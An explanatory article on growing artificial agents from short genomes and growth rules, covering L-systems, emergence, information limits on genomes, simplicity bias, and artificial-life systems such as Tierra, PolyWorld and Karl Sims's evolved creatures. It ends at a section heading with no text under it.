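# Compact developmental specifications: growing agents whose behaviour was not directly programmed

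## What does it mean to specify an agent by how it develops?

A compact developmental specification is a short program from which an agent grows. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as an animal, a robot or a character in a simulation. The program contains rules for building the agent, for changing it with experience or for rewarding it, but doesn't list what the agent should do. The idea is modelled on living things. A spider's egg, for example, contains DNA and the machinery of a cell, and it grows into an animal that spins webs. Researchers in artificial life, the field that builds lifelike systems in software and hardware, have made artificial counterparts since the 1980s. A small program can apparently produce a large repertoire of behaviour, but it is not obvious how it does so, how much behaviour it can produce, or where the extra detail comes from.

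Most of the vocabulary comes from biology. The genome is the compact specification, whether an animal inherits it, a computer evolves it or a person writes it. The phenotype is the finished agent, meaning its body, network and behaviour. The decoder is the fixed process that turns a genome into a phenotype, which is cell biology in an animal and a simulator's growth rules in software. A genome doesn't specify an agent without a decoder.

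Good genomes are rare, and evolution searches for them by producing variants and keeping those with high fitness. Fitness is reproductive success in nature and usually a score in a computer. This search over genomes is the outer loop, and any learning within a single lifetime is the inner loop. *L-System Genetic Encoding for Scalable Neural Network Evolution* (Stuy and Weddington, 2026) uses both. Its simulated creatures forage on a grid for up to 8,000 time steps and learn only during the first 800. Their fitness is the amount of food they collect. The next generation gets its genomes from the highest scorers but inherits nothing they learned.

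A neural network controls each of these creatures, as it does most agents in this field. The network is made of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each input *E*ₖ by a weight *w*ₖ, adds up the results and passes the sum through a firing function *f*, giving the output *V* = *f*(Σ *w*ₖ*E*ₖ). Some neurons receive input from sensors, others drive the motors, and the connections and their weights determine what the agent does in any situation. Training adjusts the weights, usually in many small steps, to reduce errors or earn more reward. A plasticity rule changes the weights while the agent lives. The best known kind is Hebbian, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. It changes each weight by Δ*w*ₖ = η*VE*ₖ, where η sets the speed of learning, so a connection strengthens when the neurons at both ends are active together.

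### Four ways to specify a walking robot

Suppose a designer wants a simulated four-legged robot to walk. The obvious way is to write an instruction for every movement: lift the left foreleg, swing it forward twenty degrees, lower it, shift the weight, and so on, with extra instructions for slopes and stumbles.

The designer could instead specify the agent's neural wiring. A network of 40 neurons has 1,600 possible connections, counting those from a neuron to itself, so the specification is a table of 1,600 weights. None of these weights describes a step in the agent's behaviour, but the designer still has to specify each one.

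Growth rules are shorter. The designer might start with one body segment carrying two legs, have the segment copy itself once, give each leg the same six-neuron circuit, and connect neighbouring circuits. A centipede would need hardly any more text than the four-legged robot.

The designer could instead leave most of the weights random and write a learning rule and a reward, say one point for every centimetre forward and a large penalty for falling. The robot would then have to learn to walk by trial and error. A reward signal fixed by the genome is called an innate reward. Designers can also combine these approaches, as animals seem to do when they grow a body and a brain and then learn with them.

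### One string, encoded three ways

A very small example shows what growth rules can do. Take two letters and two rules: replace every A with AB, and replace every B with A. Start from a single A and apply the rules to all the letters at once. The first five strings are

A, AB, ABA, ABAAB, ABAABABA.

The strings have lengths 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. From the third onward, each string is the previous one followed by the one before that, so the lengths form the Fibonacci sequence. After 20 steps the string has 17,711 letters.

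This is an L-system, a rewriting grammar that the biologist Aristid Lindenmayer introduced in 1968 to describe how plants and simple organisms grow. Prusinkiewicz and Lindenmayer explain in *Graphical modeling using L-systems* (1990) that the rules act on all letters at once because many cells in an organism may divide at the same time. Their four-rule version, which also tracks which way each cell faces, reproduces the sequence of long and short cells in a filament of the bacterium *Anabaena catenula*.

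A direct encoding has a separate entry for every part of the phenotype, which here means writing out all 17,711 letters. An indirect encoding reuses its entries. The L-system is an indirect encoding because its two rules, starting letter and number of steps (20) fit on one line, and the rule for A is applied 17,710 times. It is also a developmental encoding, since it builds the string in steps and each step depends on the string so far.

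Some indirect encodings involve no development. A formula can also produce the same string. With φ ≈ 1.618, the golden ratio, the letter at position *k* is A if ⌊(*k*+1)φ⌋ − ⌊*k*φ⌋ equals 2 and B if it equals 1, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The same formula serves every position, but it doesn't use any earlier stage of the string, so letter 10,000 can be worked out without knowing the other 9,999.

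Because rules are reused, a single mutation can change much of the phenotype. Changing one letter of the written-out string changes only one letter of the phenotype, but if the second rule becomes "replace B with B", twenty steps produce an A followed by twenty Bs, which is 17,690 letters shorter than before. Reuse also limits what a genome can describe. Stuy and Weddington specified networks of 256 neurons both directly and with rewriting rules. The direct version was a table of 65,536 cells that could describe any pattern of connections. The rewriting version needed only roughly a hundred letters and 64 weight values, but it could describe only the networks that its rules can build.

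Running the rules forward is easy, but finding rules that grow a particular structure is much harder. Prusinkiewicz and Lindenmayer judged the algorithms available for this in 1990 too limited to be of practical use for higher plants. That difficulty is a good reason to have an outer loop.

### What "not directly programmed" means

A behaviour is not directly programmed when nothing in the genome or the decoder describes it, and it appears only once the agent has developed and is interacting with its surroundings. Chris Langton (1988), summing up an early workshop on artificial life, similarly observed that the most lifelike systems presented there had rules for simple parts but none for the behaviour of the whole.

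Behaviour that was not directly programmed can still be behaviour that someone wanted. Someone who breeds robots for distance travelled wants them to walk, but the score measures only the distance and leaves the gait open. How directly a score programs the behaviour is a matter of degree. A score that rewarded the robot for each correct joint angle at each moment would be the original list of movements in another form.

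Behaviour that was not directly programmed can still be predictable. In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère discuss a robot programmed with two tendencies, to avoid obstacles and to seek walls. Together these make it follow walls, although no part of its controller represents "the same distance from the wall". Anyone who knows the two tendencies can readily deduce that the robot will follow walls, even though nobody programmed it to.

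### Weak emergence

In harder cases, reading the rules is not enough. The philosopher Mark Bedau defined these cases in *Weak Emergence* (1997). In a system of small parts that change according to a rule, a large-scale property is weakly emergent if simulation is the only way to derive it from the rule and the external conditions. The external conditions are the starting state and anything that later enters from outside, including chance events.

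Bedau's main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three are. One five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, grows wildly and throws off smaller moving patterns. As far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether it would grow for ever was to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps.

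The growing string's rules are just as short, but the formula gives any letter without growing the string, so its letters are not weakly emergent. A compact developmental genome can therefore have an entirely predictable phenotype.

Bedau meant "only by simulation" strictly, so that even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps, whatever anybody knows. Bedau conceded that proofs of this are generally missing, including for the R pentomino, and relied on empirical support. Some philosophers doubt that the strict reading can be sustained. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* recounts Wilson's 2013 objection that weak emergence can only be a fact about our knowledge. For someone building agents, a looser reading is usually enough, in which a behaviour is weakly emergent if it follows from the rules but in practice can be found only by running them. On this reading, a behaviour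 could stop counting as weakly emergent if better mathematics supplied a shortcut.

Strong emergence is a different and far more contentious claim. In *Varieties of Emergence*, David Chalmers applies the term to high-level facts that nobody could deduce from the low-level facts even in principle. Bedau found one version, in which wholes exert an irreducible causal influence on their parts, "uncomfortably like magic". Explaining a deterministic simulation doesn't require strong emergence, because the computer produces every event by applying the rules.

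### Testing the definition on simulated birds

Animators who wanted a flock of birds once had to script each bird's path, which was tedious. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, instead gave every simulated bird, or "boid", the same three rules. In order of priority, a boid avoids collisions with nearby flockmates, tries to match their speed and heading, and tries to stay close to them. Boids released near one another form a flock that moves in roughly one direction, turns together, and can split to pass around both sides of an obstacle.

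Only the rules for each boid are programmed, but some of the flock's features follow from those rules more directly than others. Staying together follows almost directly from an instruction to stay close. Splitting is a better example of behaviour that was not programmed, because no rule mentions it. The flock splits because each boid responds only to its neighbours. In an earlier version, every boid was drawn towards the centre of the whole flock, which made scattered boids converge all at once.

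Reynolds used random numbers to set the boids' starting positions and speeds, and noted that a regular arrangement would do as well. He described everything after that as completely deterministic and repeatable, so randomness does not explain the result. Even so, he did not know in advance how a simulation would proceed, and as deadlines approached he complained that "these darn boids seem to have a mind of their own". Part of the complexity came from their environment. A flock left alone settled into a steady state that Reynolds found rather sterile, and obstacles made its motion more intricate.

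Surprise is a poor test of emergence too. Ronald and colleagues proposed that a system counts as emergent only if its behaviour still surprises an observer who knows the design. They noted that flocking clearly met this standard in 1987 but might not have met it a dozen years later, because computer graphics had made it familiar. Chalmers uses "weak emergence" to mean unexpected behaviour, but under Bedau's definition of the term, familiarity makes no difference. Programmers now expect the three rules to produce a flock because they have seen many runs, and Bedau allows for regularities discovered this way. They still have to run the simulation to learn where a particular flock will split.

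### Turing's child machine

Boids neither grow nor learn, and Reynolds wrote their rules by hand. Alan Turing (1950) had already proposed programming the mind of a child and then educating it. Turing guessed that a machine able to pass for a human in conversation would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. At Turing's own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people could write that much in fifty years, provided they threw nothing away. "Some more expeditious method seems desirable", Turing remarked. Turing hoped that a child's brain resembles a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and so would be easy to program.

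Turing's proposal contains both loops. In the outer loop, the experimenter teaches one child machine, sees how well it learns, and tries another. Turing compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it. In the inner loop, rewards would make the events that led up to them more likely to recur, and punishments would do the opposite. Turing saw that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" but could still predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent.

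Turing also argued that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of these signals. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore wanted other, "unemotional" channels as well, through which a teacher could give the machine orders in a symbolic language.

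## How can a small program specify something much larger than itself?

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and a genome of about 100 million DNA letters. Each letter is one of four, so it carries two bits, and the genome can hold about 2 × 10⁸ bits. A table with one bit for every possible connection between the neurons needs 302² bits, or about 9 × 10⁴. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that the worm's genome could in principle list the wiring. The list would fill less than a two-thousandth of the genome, or a few times that if it also gave the strength of each connection.

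For humans, by contrast, Shuvaev and colleagues put the genome at about 10⁹ bits and the wiring of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, at 10¹⁵ bits or more. A list of the connections would be around a million times too long to fit in the genome. The genome's small capacity therefore limits how much wiring parents can pass on, a constraint called the genomic bottleneck.

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Anthony Zador (2019) estimated how much information it would take to list every connection in the human brain. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with a thousand connections each. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, so listing the targets of all 10¹⁴ connections takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters, or 6 × 10⁹ bits, a little under a gigabyte. Zador put the shortfall at six orders of magnitude or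 more, though these figures give slightly less, a factor of about 600,000. For the mouse, *Constructive connectomics* estimates that a naive encoding of the brain's wiring would take roughly 10 terabytes, about ten thousand times the capacity of a typical mammalian genome.

These estimates agree fairly well, but they share some assumptions. They treat the whole genome as available for wiring the brain, although it also has to specify a liver and an immune system, so the real gap is wider. They also count the information needed to specify the exact destination of every connection, as if any neuron could connect to any other and only one pattern would work. *Constructive connectomics* argues that this allows too many possible configurations and so overestimates the information needed. Two people's brains can differ in a great many connections and both work. The figure of 10¹⁵ bits is therefore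 the information needed to list every connection, and nobody has measured how much of that a working brain needs.

A bigger genome wouldn't close the gap. Zador mentions a lungfish whose genome is more than 40 times the size of ours, but even that would be about 15,000 times too small to list the connections in a human brain. Zador suspects the limit is useful, because it favours general wiring rules over details that suit only one situation.

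### Description length

A genome too small to list every part of a structure may still be able to describe it. The description length of an object *x*, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that produces *x* on a fixed machine. The 17,711-letter string in the previous section has a very small description length because its growth rules fit on one line. A record of 17,711 coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record.

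The choice of machine has a limited effect on description length. If an interpreter lets machine U run programs meant for machine V, any program for V works on U with the interpreter placed in front of it. The description length on U therefore exceeds the one on V by no more than the length of the interpreter. The same holds in the other direction, so the difference between the two stays below a constant, however large the object is. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, note that this result, the invariance theorem, is why people usually speak of *K*(*x*) without naming a machine. The constant is negligible for very large objects, but it can easily be larger than a 500-bit genome.

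No general method can compute *K*(*x*). Some short programs run forever, and no procedure can identify all of them, so a shorter program that is still running might eventually print *x*. Researchers instead use compression software, which gives an estimate that can be far too high. For example, an ordinary compressor shrinks the digits of π no more than it would random digits, although a short program can print any number of them.

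### The counting limit

If the decoder is fixed and the genome is *n* bits long, there are 2ⁿ possible genomes. The decoder turns each genome into exactly one phenotype, and several genomes may produce the same phenotype, so there are at most 2ⁿ phenotypes. This limit holds whatever growth rule the decoder uses.

A network of 100 neurons has 10,000 possible connections, each present or absent, and so 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible wirings. A 500-bit genome can specify at most 2⁵⁰⁰ of them, or about one in 10²⁸⁶⁰.

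Counting also shows that almost no wiring has a short description. There are fewer than 2⁹⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 9,990 bits, so fewer than one wiring in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the full list. If the decoder is simple, the wirings a small genome can specify are therefore rare, and they are regular in the sense that some rule or repetition makes a short description possible.

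Shuvaev and colleagues give the example of the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours", which specifies a grid of any size. Also requiring the neighbours to be of opposite colours gives a more intricate network. They add that many brain regions repeat one module many times. But they concede that such simple rules don't usually produce networks capable of complex computation, and that repeated modules can't directly encode a spider's ability to build a web or a rat's fear of the smell of foxes.

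Their alternative is to give each neuron a set of yes-or-no tags, like the marker molecules on a real neuron's surface. A small network takes the tags of two neurons as input and computes the strength of their connection. Thirty-four tags are enough to tell 10¹⁰ neurons apart. The size of the smallest such genome grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, but a genome of n bits can still specify at most 2ⁿ different wirings. Experiments on trained networks, described later, test whether any of those wirings does something useful.

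Which shapes count as regular depends on the decoder. *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly* (Agrawal, Bohlin and Louis, 2026) studies simulated cubes with sticky faces. The genome lists the kinds of cube and which faces stick together, and growth starts from one cube and adds others until no sticky face is left open. Four cubes in a straight rod have the same symmetry as four cubes in a square, but the rod needs much more information. A single kind of cube can close up into a square, while a rod made of one kind would never stop growing. A person can describe a rod or an L-shape in a few words by counting its cubes, but the genome has to include different kinds of cube to mark how far growth has got. A rod of *n* cubes needs ⌊*n*/2⌋ + 1 kinds. An L-shape needs *n* − 1, almost one per cube, so a genome with five kinds can't reliably build an L of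 more than six cubes.

### Where the rest of the information comes from

An adult animal contains far more detail than its genome could list, and the extra detail has to come from outside the genome. Running a program can't create it, because the output of a deterministic program has a description no longer than the program, its input and the machine's rules combined.

Some of the information needed to build the organism is in the decoder. Mitchell and Cheney (2024) explain in *The Genomic Code* that a fertilised egg comes with a particular set of proteins, and that its DNA is packaged so that proteins can reach only some parts of it. The decoder also changes as the embryo grows, because each new type of cell has its own mixture of proteins and so reads the same genome differently.

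Genes also don't have to encode the physics by which proteins fold, membranes stretch and cells stick together. Mitchell and Cheney compare this to baking, where the recipe doesn't have to describe the chemistry that happens in the oven. Anyone growing artificial creatures has to provide a virtual physics instead.

The environment contributes throughout life, mainly through learning. Zador gives the example of a fruit-eating animal that might be born with a tendency to look for trees but would have to learn where the local groves are. No genome could specify their locations, because they differ from place to place. Training data play a similar role in large AI models.

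The last source is chance. Animals with identical genomes, raised in effectively identical conditions, still differ, partly because molecular processes are noisy. Chance can supply any number of bits. One line of code that tosses a coin for each of 10,000 connections will produce a wiring with a description length of around 10,000 bits. But nobody selected those bits for anything, and the next run will produce different ones. Most simulators supply even less information, because they compute their "random" numbers from a short starting value, the seed, so running the program again with the same seed gives the same creature.

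### Short genome, long specification

Moving information into the decoder can make a genome arbitrarily short. For example, if a programmer stores two agents' complete wirings, each 10,000 bits long, in the simulator, the genome needs only one bit, 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second. Such a short genome is not an achievement, because the simulator already contains both wirings.

The proper accounting uses an inequality that Dingle and colleagues also rely on:

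*K*(*x*) ≤ *K*(*x* | *f*, *n*) + *K*(*f*) + *K*(*n*) + constant.

Here *x* is the phenotype, *f* is the decoder and *n* is the number of possible genomes. The first term on the right is the length of the shortest description of *x* given the decoder and *n*, which is about one bit in the example. The second term is the description length of the decoder, which is around 20,000 bits if the stored wirings have no pattern. Only the sum measures how compact the specification is.

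Counting the whole decoder as part of every agent's specification would be unfair, though. A general physics simulator can be used for thousands of different robots, and may have been written without legs in mind. But a simulator with a built-in routine for coordinating four legs already contains part of the walking. A useful test of any impressively small genome is to ask what else its decoder could have grown. If the decoder could have grown nothing very different, it probably contains much of the design.

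### Simplicity bias

The counting limit caps the number of phenotypes a genome can reach, but it doesn't show which ones are common. This matters because the outer loop has to work with whatever random genomes and random mutations produce.

Suppose a phenotype requires specific values for only *k* of the genome's *n* bits. Then 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of the 2ⁿ genomes produce it, a share of 2⁻ᵏ. Each additional required bit halves the share. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, illustrate this with monkeys at a keyboard of *M* keys. A monkey typing at random has a 1/*M*¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of producing the first thousand digits of 0101…. If a computer runs whatever the monkey types, the monkey needs to type only a 21-character command to print "01" 500 times, and the chance rises to 1/*M*²¹.

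For a machine that can run any program, Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that the probability *P*(*x*) of getting *x* from a random program is 2⁻ᴷ⁽ˣ⁾, up to a constant factor. Most decoders can't run any program, and *K*(*x*) can't be computed, so Dingle and colleagues derived a weaker result for them:

*P*(*x*) ≲ 2^(−*aK̃*(*x*) − *b*).

*K̃*(*x*) is an estimate of the description length, usually from compression, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the decoder but not on *x*. Anyone who has the decoder can, in principle, run every genome and tabulate how often each phenotype appears. A standard coding method then gives each phenotype a code word of about −log₂ *P*(*x*) bits, so common phenotypes get shorter code words than rare ones. Each code word describes its phenotype, so a common phenotype has a short description for anyone who has the decoder. If the decoder is simple, including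 it in the description adds few bits, and the description is still short. The last step, replacing the true description length with an estimate and adding the two constants, is an assumption that has to be tested.

Dingle and colleagues tested all the valid L-systems with a single starting letter and rules of up to nine symbols. About 3% of the resulting branching shapes accounted for half of the L-systems, and the common shapes were simple. The bias was even stronger in the folding of RNA, a molecule related to DNA, where fewer than 0.1% of the folded shapes accounted for half of all sequences of 55 letters.

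Johnston and colleagues then asked whether the bias survives natural selection. They evolved flat shapes made of square tiles and gave the highest fitness to every shape with exactly 16 tiles. The 17 most symmetrical of the 13,079,255 possible 16-tile shapes accounted for about 30% of the shapes that took over their populations. Selection explains why the winners had 16 tiles but not why so many were symmetrical, since an irregular shape of 16 tiles scored just as well.

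Clusters of real proteins also tend to be symmetrical. This evidence is weaker because nobody knows everything that selection favoured in these clusters. Johnston and colleagues also admit that the very close numerical match with their tiles is probably partly luck. They also varied the 156 parameters in a model of the yeast cell's division cycle, and the natural cycle was the simplest they found and the most common.

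The 2026 review *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* lists an exponential bias towards simple phenotypes among the properties that maps from genomes to phenotypes share. In the same year, Agrawal and colleagues found this bias in their sticky cubes after trying a billion random genomes. In 98.3% of those trials, the cubes grew without limit or formed different shapes on different runs, and more than half of the remaining genomes produced a single cube. Random genomes favour simple phenotypes, but the simplest ones are mostly useless. This bias helps an outer loop find a complicated agent only if the agent has enough regularity to exploit.

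The formula also gives only an upper bound, so a simple phenotype can still be very rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* showed that phenotypes far below the bound come from unusually simple genomes. Since most genomes aren't simple, only a small fraction of them can produce these phenotypes. Any one simple phenotype may be far likelier than any one complex phenotype, but most random genomes can still give complex results because there can be vastly more complex phenotypes.

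The decoder has to be simple too. Dingle and colleagues built one from a 32 × 32 table of random entries, each −1 or +1. It strongly favoured some outputs, but these weren't simple, because their patterns came mostly from the table. When they instead built the table by repeating a single row, shifted one place each time, the decoder favoured simple outputs, provided the row was simple. Nobody had yet worked out exactly which systems show this bias, according to *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* (2024).

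There is little evidence from whole growing bodies. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* found simplicity bias in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, branching figures that a computer draws from a few numerical genes, but warned that real development would be much harder to test. Johnston and colleagues expect the bias to be weak in traits that many genes influence, since those traits may vary about equally in all directions. Much of animal behaviour could consist of such traits.

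### Is the genome a program?

Biologists disagree about whether to call the genome a blueprint. Zador writes that genomes contain "blueprints" for wiring up a nervous system, and suggests that a worm's genome could amount to a lookup table of connections. Mitchell and Cheney reject the term because each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the building, whereas no stretch of DNA corresponds to a particular piece of the body. A blueprint also shows the finished product but not how to build it, and it leaves little room for the variation seen in real development.

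For large brains this disagreement is mostly over a word, because Zador also says that the genome encodes wiring rules, not behaviours. For the worm the disagreement is real. Mitchell and Cheney hold that genomes contain no direct description of the end product at all. The arithmetic doesn't refute them, because it shows only that a list of the worm's connections would fit in the genome, not that the genome contains one.

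Ernst Mayr and, separately, François Jacob and Jacques Monod introduced the term "program" to biology in 1961. It is a better word than "blueprint" because a program describes steps rather than a result. Mitchell and Cheney object that it suggests explicit instructions carried out one after another, with every detail fixed in advance. They also warn that calling the orderly steps of an embryo's growth a program doesn't show that the DNA contains a matching program, since those steps are what biologists want to explain.

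One can defend the idea that the genome encodes an algorithm without claiming that it contains tidy instructions. In *The Self-Assembling Brain*, Hiesinger treats growth as the process that unfolds genetic information into a brain, and asks whether artificial intelligence can do without it. Such an algorithm needn't describe its result, just as the short rules of the Game of Life don't describe the patterns that appear. *Constructive connectomics* proposes that, as cells divide, their family tree leaves gradients of gene activity across the tissue, and that growing nerve fibres follow these gradients, so no gene needs to specify a fibre's destination.

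Mitchell and Cheney prefer to call the genome a generative model. They compare it to part of an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses images into a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds them. After training on pictures of horses, the network can produce new pictures of horses from the few numbers in that layer. In this analogy, the genome is the middle layer, evolution compresses and development rebuilds. The analogy allows for noise and for many genes each having a small effect on many traits. It also suggests how breeders can change one trait without changing others, since combinations of numbers in the middle layer can control separate features in images of faces.

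They acknowledge where the model fails. An embryo has to build its own decoder as it develops, and each animal inherits a finished genome, whereas a neural network starts from random weights. They claim the model's advantage over the older metaphors is that it can be made mathematical. So far this is more of a promise, since their own open questions include what the model's "data format" is.

Developmental systems theory, which Mitchell and Cheney trace to Susan Oyama, raises a more basic objection. An organism inherits a cell, an environment and sometimes a culture along with its DNA, and changing any of them can change how it develops. On this view, there is no reason to single out the genome as the place where the information is. Mitchell and Cheney answer that the view is too vague to build a theory on, and that the genome has a distinctive role as a store of information about the organism's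 form. They point out that genomes in the previous generation directed even the egg's proteins and the packaging of its DNA. A supporter of Oyama can reply that those genomes also needed cells to read them, and so on back to the beginning of life. Mitchell and Cheney partly meet this reply by allowing that the genome and the egg together might be the generative model, with the genome as its compressed part.

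The counting limit holds whatever anyone calls the genome. With the egg, the environment and the accidents of development all held fixed, *n* bits of DNA can distinguish at most 2ⁿ organisms. This is consistent with Oyama's point, since one could equally hold the DNA fixed and count the organisms that the environments distinguish. In artificial work, there is a practical reason to treat the genome as special, because it is usually the only part the outer loop changes.

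The science writer Philip Ball rejects engineering metaphors for the genome in *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (Quanta Magazine, 2026). He explains that the proteins that switch human genes on and off work in groups, and that the same protein can activate a gene in one type of cell and suppress it in another. Some DNA switches lie millions of letters from the genes they affect, and the DNA has to fold into loops to bring the two together. The effect of a stretch of DNA therefore depends on its shape, its history and signals from outside the cell. Ball concludes that the genome is not an algorithm, and prefers the geneticist Barbara McClintock's phrase, "a highly sensitive organ of the cell".

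The biology is not in dispute, but Ball's conclusion goes too far. The argument applies only to a program that predictably gives the same outcome in every situation. Many programs don't, because they take input, keep records of what has happened and use random numbers. Mitchell and Cheney's model also allows the outcome to vary with conditions. They cite ants and bees, in which one genome can produce a worker or a queen. Ball's doubt that anyone can predict an organism from its DNA sequence alone is better founded, because some of the relevant information was never in the sequence.

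In artificial life, the genome is literally a program. It is a file, its decoder is a simulator, and researchers can inspect both. Mitchell and Cheney observe that experimenters have mostly written the decoder by hand before searching for good genomes, so some of their creatures' abilities may come from choices that are not recorded in any genome.

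## What did artificial-life researchers specify, and what behaviour appeared?

Around 1950 the mathematician John von Neumann worked out on paper how a machine could build a copy of itself. His machine occupies a cellular automaton, a grid of cells like the one in the Game of Life. It has a constructor and a long tape of instructions, and it uses the tape twice. First the constructor follows the instructions to build a second constructor. Then it copies the tape without following it and attaches the copy to the new constructor. Because of this second step, the tape doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another description, and so on forever. The tape serves as a genome, and von Neumann designed it before anyone knew the structure of DNA. But he specified every part of the machine, and it does only what he planned.

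Artificial life became a field in 1987, when Chris Langton brought together researchers from several disciplines to study life as it could be as well as life as it is. Later designers usually specified a world and a genome format, and left the rest to evolution or learning.

### Tierra

*Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, by the University of Delaware biologist Thomas Ray, describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which self-copying programs compete for memory and processor time. Ray wrote a single ancestor by hand, 80 instructions long. It finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, calculates its length, allocates that much free memory, copies itself there one instruction at a time and splits off the copy. There are 32 possible instructions, so each takes five bits and the whole genome takes 400. Ray had written the ancestor to debug the simulator and gave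 it no ability beyond copying itself.

Ray also wrote the rules of the programs' environment. The programs take turns on the processor. When the memory is about 80% full, the system starts killing programs, mostly those that are old or make many errors. Bits occasionally flip at random. A program can overwrite only its own memory, but it can read and run any other program's code. To find a routine, a program searches the surrounding memory for a matching pattern.

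Parasites usually appeared within the first few million executed instructions. A single flipped bit in instruction 42 is enough to produce one, by turning the pattern that marks the copying routine into the pattern that marks the end of the program. The mutant then measures its own length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions, which leaves out the copying routine. Its offspring can't reproduce alone, but when they search for the missing routine, they may find a neighbour's and run it.

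Resistant programs of 79 instructions then appeared, followed by a 51-instruction parasite that could get round their resistance. When a parasite ran the code of a "hyper-parasite", the hyper-parasite captured the parasite's processor and used it to copy itself. This drove the parasites extinct. Programs of 61 instructions that could reproduce only next to similar programs appeared next, along with 27-instruction cheats that sat between them and intercepted the processor as it passed. Ray told the University of Delaware's *Messenger* that he "had no idea" Tierra would produce all these types.

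Two of Ray's rules made parasitism possible. One let programs run each other's code, and the other let them find that code by matching a pattern. Ray didn't write parasites into either rule or foresee them. He did give the programs the ability to copy themselves, which he described as using engineering to skip the early history of life so he could study what came later.

### PolyWorld

Unlike programs in Tierra, Larry Yaeger's agents have bodies and senses. Yaeger, then at Apple, gave them simple vision and neural networks and put them in a flat world where food grows. Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* lists their genes. A few set the agent's size, strength, top speed, lifespan and so on. The others describe the brain statistically, giving the number of neurons in each group, how densely each pair of groups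 connects, how orderly those connections are and how fast they learn. No gene gives the strength of an individual connection. The decoder sets the strengths at random and feeds the network visual noise before birth, and a Hebbian rule adjusts them from then on. A brain of up to 185 neurons takes 2,146 genes of eight bits each. Yaeger's earlier direct encoding needed 40,000 genes for 200 neurons.

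Yaeger hand-coded seven behaviours and gave each its own neuron: eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, narrowing the field of view and lighting up the face. An agent standing on food eats if its eating neuron is active enough. At first the system bred agents according to a makeshift score for eating, mating, moving and living long. Once a population could sustain itself by mating, the score no longer mattered.

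In one early world without barriers, a population of "frenetic joggers" ran straight ahead at full speed, always ready to eat and mate, and bumped into enough food and partners to survive. "Edge runners" circled the border, where they found mates and the remains of other runners. "Indolent cannibals" stayed beside their parents and offspring, and mated with, fought and ate each other. Similar colonies still evolved when Yaeger removed the food that corpses left behind, so the cannibals' main advantage was a supply of mates.

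Later agents fled or fought back when attacked, slowed down on food, circled it, and followed one another. The evidence for these behaviours is weaker, because Yaeger identified them by watching and had not analysed the brains responsible, and the foraging and following appeared in only one simulation. Yaeger noted that following requires only an attraction to bright or moving objects. Yaeger had built in the actions the agents could take, and evolution and learning determined when they took them.

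### Sims's virtual creatures

PolyWorld's genome could change an agent's proportions but not its body plan. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved bodies and controllers together, using a genome in the form of a directed graph (nodes joined by arrows). Each node describes one kind of block-shaped body part, giving its dimensions, joint type and repeat limit. Each arrow gives the position, angle and size of the next part, and whether it is mirrored. The decoder starts at a root node, builds that part and follows the arrows to the next ones. If an arrow leads back to its own node, the part repeats until it reaches its limit. Some arrows apply only at the end of a repetition, so an arm can end in a hand.

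Suppose a segment node has an arrow to itself, with a limit of four, and two arrows to a leg node, one of them mirrored. The leg node has an arrow to itself, with a limit of two. The decoder turns these two nodes and four arrows into 20 blocks, which form four segments and eight legs of two blocks each.

The decoder builds the controller along with the body. Each node contains a smaller graph of sensors, neurons and connections to the joints, and the decoder copies this circuit every time it copies the part. In the example, all 16 leg parts get the same circuit. Neurons in one part can take signals from the part it is attached to or the parts attached to it, so neighbouring parts can coordinate. Each creature also has a single group of neurons that isn't copied with the parts and can synchronise movement across the whole body.

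Sims typically bred populations of 300 for 50 to 100 generations and kept the best fifth each generation. He scored the creatures on speed in water or on land, jump height, or how well they approached a light. Neither the genome format nor the score specified how they should move. Some swimmers were snake-like and others paddled with flippers, while the land animals included inchworms, hoppers and creatures that rocked forward by wagging an appendage in the air.

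Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and early 2000, and *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how much help it needed. They credited the beauty of Sims's movements as much to the accurate physics as to the controllers. They made wave-generating neurons more common in random genomes and used joints that turn towards a requested angle, which produced useful movements much sooner. Many runs still got stuck on swimmers that gave one push and drifted. Rewarding plain forward movement took a lot of adjustment, although they had hoped to give only a high-level description of what they wanted. They also checked runs early and continued the ones that seemed interesting, so their own choices also contributed to the variety.

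### Creatures

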